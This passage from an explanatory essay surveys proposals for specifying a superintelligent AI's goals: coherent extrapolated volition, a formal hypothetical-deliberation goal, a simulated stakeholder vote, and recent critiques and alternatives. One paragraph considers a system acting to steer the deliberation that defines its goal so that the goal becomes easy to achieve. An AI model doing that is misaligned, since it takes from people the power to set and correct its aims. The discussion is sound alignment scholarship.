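The system acts only where the results converge and cohere. Convergence is about how predictable humanity's wishes are. If they depend on decisions that people have not made yet, the system should leave the options open. Coherence is about agreement between people, but it isn't decided by simple majority. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. For example, if each person in the smaller group cared ten times as much, weighting preferences by strength would favour that group by 100 to 60. He gives no formula, and any formula would have to compare different people's feelings, a kind of comparison that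 Arrow rejected.

Finally, people's wishes about the extrapolation itself count. The system checks whether a person would want a particular desire included before working out what that desire implies. People's extrapolated volitions can also rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

### How far to extrapolate

Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He would accept a short-distance result as soon as he heard it but wouldn't understand a long-distance one.

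The system should need much stronger grounds for making something happen than for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it is probably a reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If spread and muddle are too great, the system should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

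Eliezer Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting point rather than a permanent government. Its first task would be to find out what arrangement people would want, which might be a constitution, a different AI system or no such system. While writing his paper on CEV, he came to doubt his rules about coherence, because requiring wide agreement could make it too hard to replace a poor starting procedure.

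### Why include everyone?

Yudkowsky argues that programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger say in humanity's future than anyone else. He tests a proposal by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a moral mistake. Neither side would follow advice to adopt the other's values, but both might agree to extrapolate everybody's volition, each expecting its own view to do well.

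Arbital's page compares people who disagree about an AI system's goals to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither scientist wants the system to assume the other's figure, but they can agree that it should work out the mass from the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because an electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, whereas people's extrapolated wishes may differ. The page accepts that this is likely, but argues that people who don't yet know the results have no good way to persuade others that one person's volition should count for more.

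A commenter on the page replies that equal weight for every living person is one of many possible starting points. A rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, and someone with many children could propose including future generations. Equal weight would also take much influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. These groups may need a larger share if the purpose is to avoid a fight.

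Equal weight does not protect minorities either. Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of extrapolated humanity might turn out to be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to build in a bill of rights, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This could prevent a disaster, but it would also let the judge veto a good future because it conflicts with present values. An ancient Greek judge, for example, might have rejected one for having too few glorious deaths.

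Yudkowsky wrote that a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have "no moral authority" and that he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it. He thought people should keep working out their own views and eventually vote directly.

### What Yudkowsky later said about using it

The Arbital page, edited by Yudkowsky and last updated in August 2023, presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence only if its makers are extremely confident that they can give it a very complicated goal. It recommends that their first advanced system do something more limited instead, because even a phrase such as "know more" is complicated and involves value judgements, and a system pursuing CEV would have to act independently on an open-ended task. Rival groups could agree in advance to use CEV later, once the immediate danger from advanced AI had passed.

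It also proposes a check in case most people turn out to be selfish:

1. The system works out everyone's CEV.
2. It works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, which can only approve or reject the first result.
3. If the contributors' CEV rejects it, the system tries again, leaving out those parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everybody else if they had the power to.
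4. The contributors' CEV votes on the new result. If it rejects that too, the system shuts down.

This gives contributors a power nobody else has, although they can't use it to specify the outcome themselves. The page's defence of this arrangement is that fairness does not require people to run a system they would regret having built.

According to the page, the system can tolerate partial disagreement. If extrapolated people all want to avoid extinction but disagree about pizza toppings, the system should prevent extinction and not interfere with the toppings. If it finds no agreement even about extinction, its makers have probably defined extrapolation badly. But they should not keep trying definitions until one gives an answer they like, because that definition may just have flaws that are harder to spot.

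### A goal defined by a hypothetical deliberation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed CEV alongside other versions of indirect normativity, a term he coined. In one, the system would use its superior intelligence to find out what is morally right, and then do it. This suits a moral realist, since what is right need not depend on anybody's wishes. But doing what is right might require enormous sacrifices from humanity, so Bostrom also considered having the system choose whichever morally permissible action humanity's CEV would prefer.

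None of these descriptions is precise enough to program. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes his construction in two steps. First, somebody makes a mathematical model of one human brain. Then they specify an environment in which that brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The brain would eventually produce a utility function, *U*, which gives each possible outcome a score. The system's goal is to maximise *U*.

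Nobody has to run the deliberation to define *U*. A mathematician can similarly define *n* as the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. She could never count them all, but she can be certain there are more than a million. In the same way, the system might predict with confidence that the brain would give human extinction a low score, long before it could predict the brain's views on art.

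The system could also act while uncertain about *U*. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the deliberator would score plan A at 10 and a 30% chance that she would score it at −50. Plan A's expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50, or −8. If the system is certain that she would score plan B at 3, it should choose B.

Because the proposal is precise, its weaknesses are easier to see. One person would set the goal for everybody, and centuries of isolated thought might drive her mad. Letting her consult simulated companions would help, but the designers would have to decide whom she could consult.

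Critics also worry that the system could influence the deliberation that defines its goal. Suppose the deliberator uses a powerful computer to predict what the system will do, and considers this when choosing *U*. The system would then have a reason to act in whatever way leads her to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. One answer is for her never to look at the system's behaviour. But she may want to look in order to learn about the world, so the designers would have to keep some information from her.

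### A simulated vote of everyone who might be affected

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the wishes of people alive now. Arbital's page argues that if these people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated volitions will take animals into account anyway, whereas giving animals votes from the start could lock in a mistake. A proposal on an internet forum for making decisions with vast consequences, such as whether to colonise space, includes future people and other species directly.

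The decision-makers first estimate what could happen under each option. They then list every being that would exist in at least one of these futures and give each a moral weight. Next, they imagine which option each being would most want them to choose. If they estimate that 45% would want a particular option, it gets a 45% chance in an imaginary lottery. This amounts to letting one randomly chosen stakeholder decide. The decision-makers average their estimates, giving more weight to those that are more precise and more independent of other people's.

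They estimate how many stakeholders would prefer each option to the lottery, and choose the option with the highest number. They don't run the lottery itself because, although it would give everybody a fair chance, it might produce a very unequal result and it ignores compromises.

Suppose 100 stakeholders have equal weight. The scores below run from 0 to 100. The lottery gives fast expansion a 45% chance, gradual expansion 20% and staying on Earth 35%.

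| Stakeholders | Fast expansion | Gradual expansion | Stay on Earth | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 59 |
| 20 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 44 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 49 |
| Approvals | 45 | 100 | 35 | |

The first group scores the lottery at 0.45 × 100 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.35 × 0 = 59, so its members approve of gradual expansion, which they score at 70. The other two groups also approve of it, so it wins although only 20 stakeholders put it first. If the first and third groups scored it at 40 instead, they would prefer the lottery, and fast expansion would win with 45 approvals. The deciders do not need to estimate exact scores, but they must judge whether stakeholders would prefer each option to the lottery.

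Who gets a vote can matter more than what the voters prefer. Suppose 45 of 100 voters approve of fast expansion, which would create 900 beings who would not otherwise exist and who would all approve of it. If those beings are counted, fast expansion wins with 945 approvals out of 1,000. The deciders could give merely possible beings less weight, but that would settle a disputed moral question before the vote.

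A lottery of this kind also gives power to people who want to harm others. In a 2023 note on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this problem in an earlier proposal by Bostrom, in which the parties bargain and a random dictator decides if they can't agree. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person and hell is worth −100, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Ordinary people would therefore rather have nothing than face the lottery, so the 1% could demand control of everything in return for not creating hell.

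The approval vote involves no bargaining, so nobody could make that demand. But the other 99% would still prefer a dreary future worth 0 over the lottery, so it would get as many approvals as a good future worth 1.

### Where the division of labour strains

In these proposals, the system supplies the facts and people supply the values, much as the town separated the two when deciding on its flood barrier. In the CEV example, Fred wants the diamond and the system works out where it is. This division is attractive because a very capable system might have far more information about rivers than people do, but no special right to decide what people should care about.

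The difficulty is that the imagined people cannot consider every argument at once, so the system also has to choose which ones they hear and in what order. The example of Ana, Ben and Carla showed that the order of conversations can change people's final views. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* allows for more arguments only if they aren't "hacking my brain". That restriction is sensible, but somebody has to decide what counts as hacking. One person might consider a tenant's vivid account of losing her home informative, while another might consider it manipulative.

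The system's factual mistakes also affect the verdict. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 10%, but the system estimates it at 5%. Even if it correctly predicts that informed residents would count the tenants' losses double and build the barrier if the chance was above 7.5%, it will conclude that they would reject the barrier. A real resident might point to the flood mark on the church wall, but the imagined residents have only the information the system predicts they would have.

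The extrapolation can also be wrong about what people would want. The language models that simulated South Korea's poll on nuclear reactors all predicted the wrong majority, and that was a much smaller task than predicting how humanity would mature. Errors accumulate as the extrapolation goes further. If it takes ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of being right when the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

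Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating a range of possibilities and acting only on what nearly all of them support. For instance, the system might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree with a proposal. That could be enough for emergency help even if the system couldn't predict any one person well. But the model that produces the 99% figure might itself be mistaken. He also says nobody should start the system until it is better than its programmers at checking whether such a system works. The system might also have to avoid simulating people in so much detail that the simulations became people themselves, and he feared this restriction could bias the results.

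### Three recent criticisms

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the search for a hidden goal that all of humanity shares. They call CEV perhaps the most perfect expression of that search and say they don't find it very useful. They start instead from what is appropriate in a particular setting, which doesn't have to come from some deeper agreement. People behave differently with friends than at the office, and a system that helps write comedy should behave differently from one that answers customers' complaints.

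Leibo and colleagues read the story of the al-Qaeda programmers as one in which fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. This overstates their agreement. The two sides agree on a procedure, and the fundamentalists expect it to lead everyone to Islam. Yudkowsky also accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the system should fail safely. Leibo and colleagues still have a strong argument for expecting less from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). If most human cooperation rests on local conventions, a system that acted only on deep agreement might have little to do.

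In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) keep an idealised target but don't let people's wishes decide everything. They think AI systems should aim to be competent, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Cultures could still differ on matters such as family duties or economic growth. Much of their evidence concerns what people want now. For example, they cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. Such evidence is a good reason not to copy present opinion, but it doesn't show that informed people would hold the same views.

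Kazeev and Phan object that CEV makes what humanity would want the final test. If idealised people approved of a doctor exaggerating a drug's benefits to keep patients taking it, a system following CEV would tell the lie, while one with a fixed honesty constraint would not. Kazeev and Phan defend their limits on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them to succeed. They also point out that CEV already assumes accuracy, since it is defined by what people would want if they knew more.

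A defender of CEV can ask, as Yudkowsky does, what happens if the people who wrote a set of fixed principles got them wrong. An absolute ban on lying would forbid a system to mislead a murderer about where his victim was hiding. If idealised people would all permit that lie, it is hard to see why the ban should override them. Kazeev and Phan could answer that a badly extrapolated volition might permit much worse lies, and that a firm rule is easier to check. They also let people publicly challenge and revise the limits. Their case therefore depends on whether designers are more likely to make serious errors when writing a short list of principles or when extrapolating the wishes of all humanity.

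*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI systems that help people flourish without settling on one idealised conception of a good life. Individuals and communities would choose their systems' aims and could keep revising them, and oversight would be spread across many legitimate centres. The proposal drops the common endpoint sought in CEV but keeps some idealisation. For example, a man who wants to stop gambling could authorise a system to help him resist his immediate wish to bet. That is close to Yudkowsky's short-distance extrapolation, except that the man has actually agreed to it.

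In 2004, Yudkowsky considered a similar alternative, a system that would give each person their own wish. He objected that someone would still have to decide who counted as an individual and what happened when people's wishes affected each other. If the designers fixed those rules at the start, nobody could correct them. A collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, but he thought the reverse would be impossible. His objection is fair against a system that nobody can change, but has less force against Laukkonen and colleagues, who propose continual adaptation and oversight by many institutions. Those institutions would still need some way to settle their disputes.

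### Asking actual people about better values

Researchers can also ask real people which changes in their values would be improvements. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), using what they call a moral graph.

A participant considers how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as a woman's request for advice about an abortion. A language model interviews the participant about what she would pay attention to in making such a choice, and summarises her answers as a value. One participant might start with the value of following religious teaching, and another with that of helping the woman understand her own reasons. Participants then read short stories about someone moving from one value to another, and are asked whether that person has become wiser. Each yes adds support for an arrow from the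 first value to the second, and the values that the arrows point to most strongly guide the chatbot's answer.

Suppose 70 of 100 participants think that moving from "give firm instructions" to "help her think it through" makes a person wiser, and 10 think the opposite move does. The graph would then rank "help her think it through" higher in that situation. It might rank firm instructions higher when somebody asks what to do about a gas leak. Participants make these comparisons themselves, so nobody has to extrapolate humanity's wishes over centuries.

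In a trial with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other participants had not judged their value the wisest. Most participants therefore found the process acceptable, but its answers could still be wrong, because participants may be misinformed and the language model that summarises their values and writes the stories can influence the result. Unlike imagined deliberators, participants can read and correct the summary of their values before anyone uses it.
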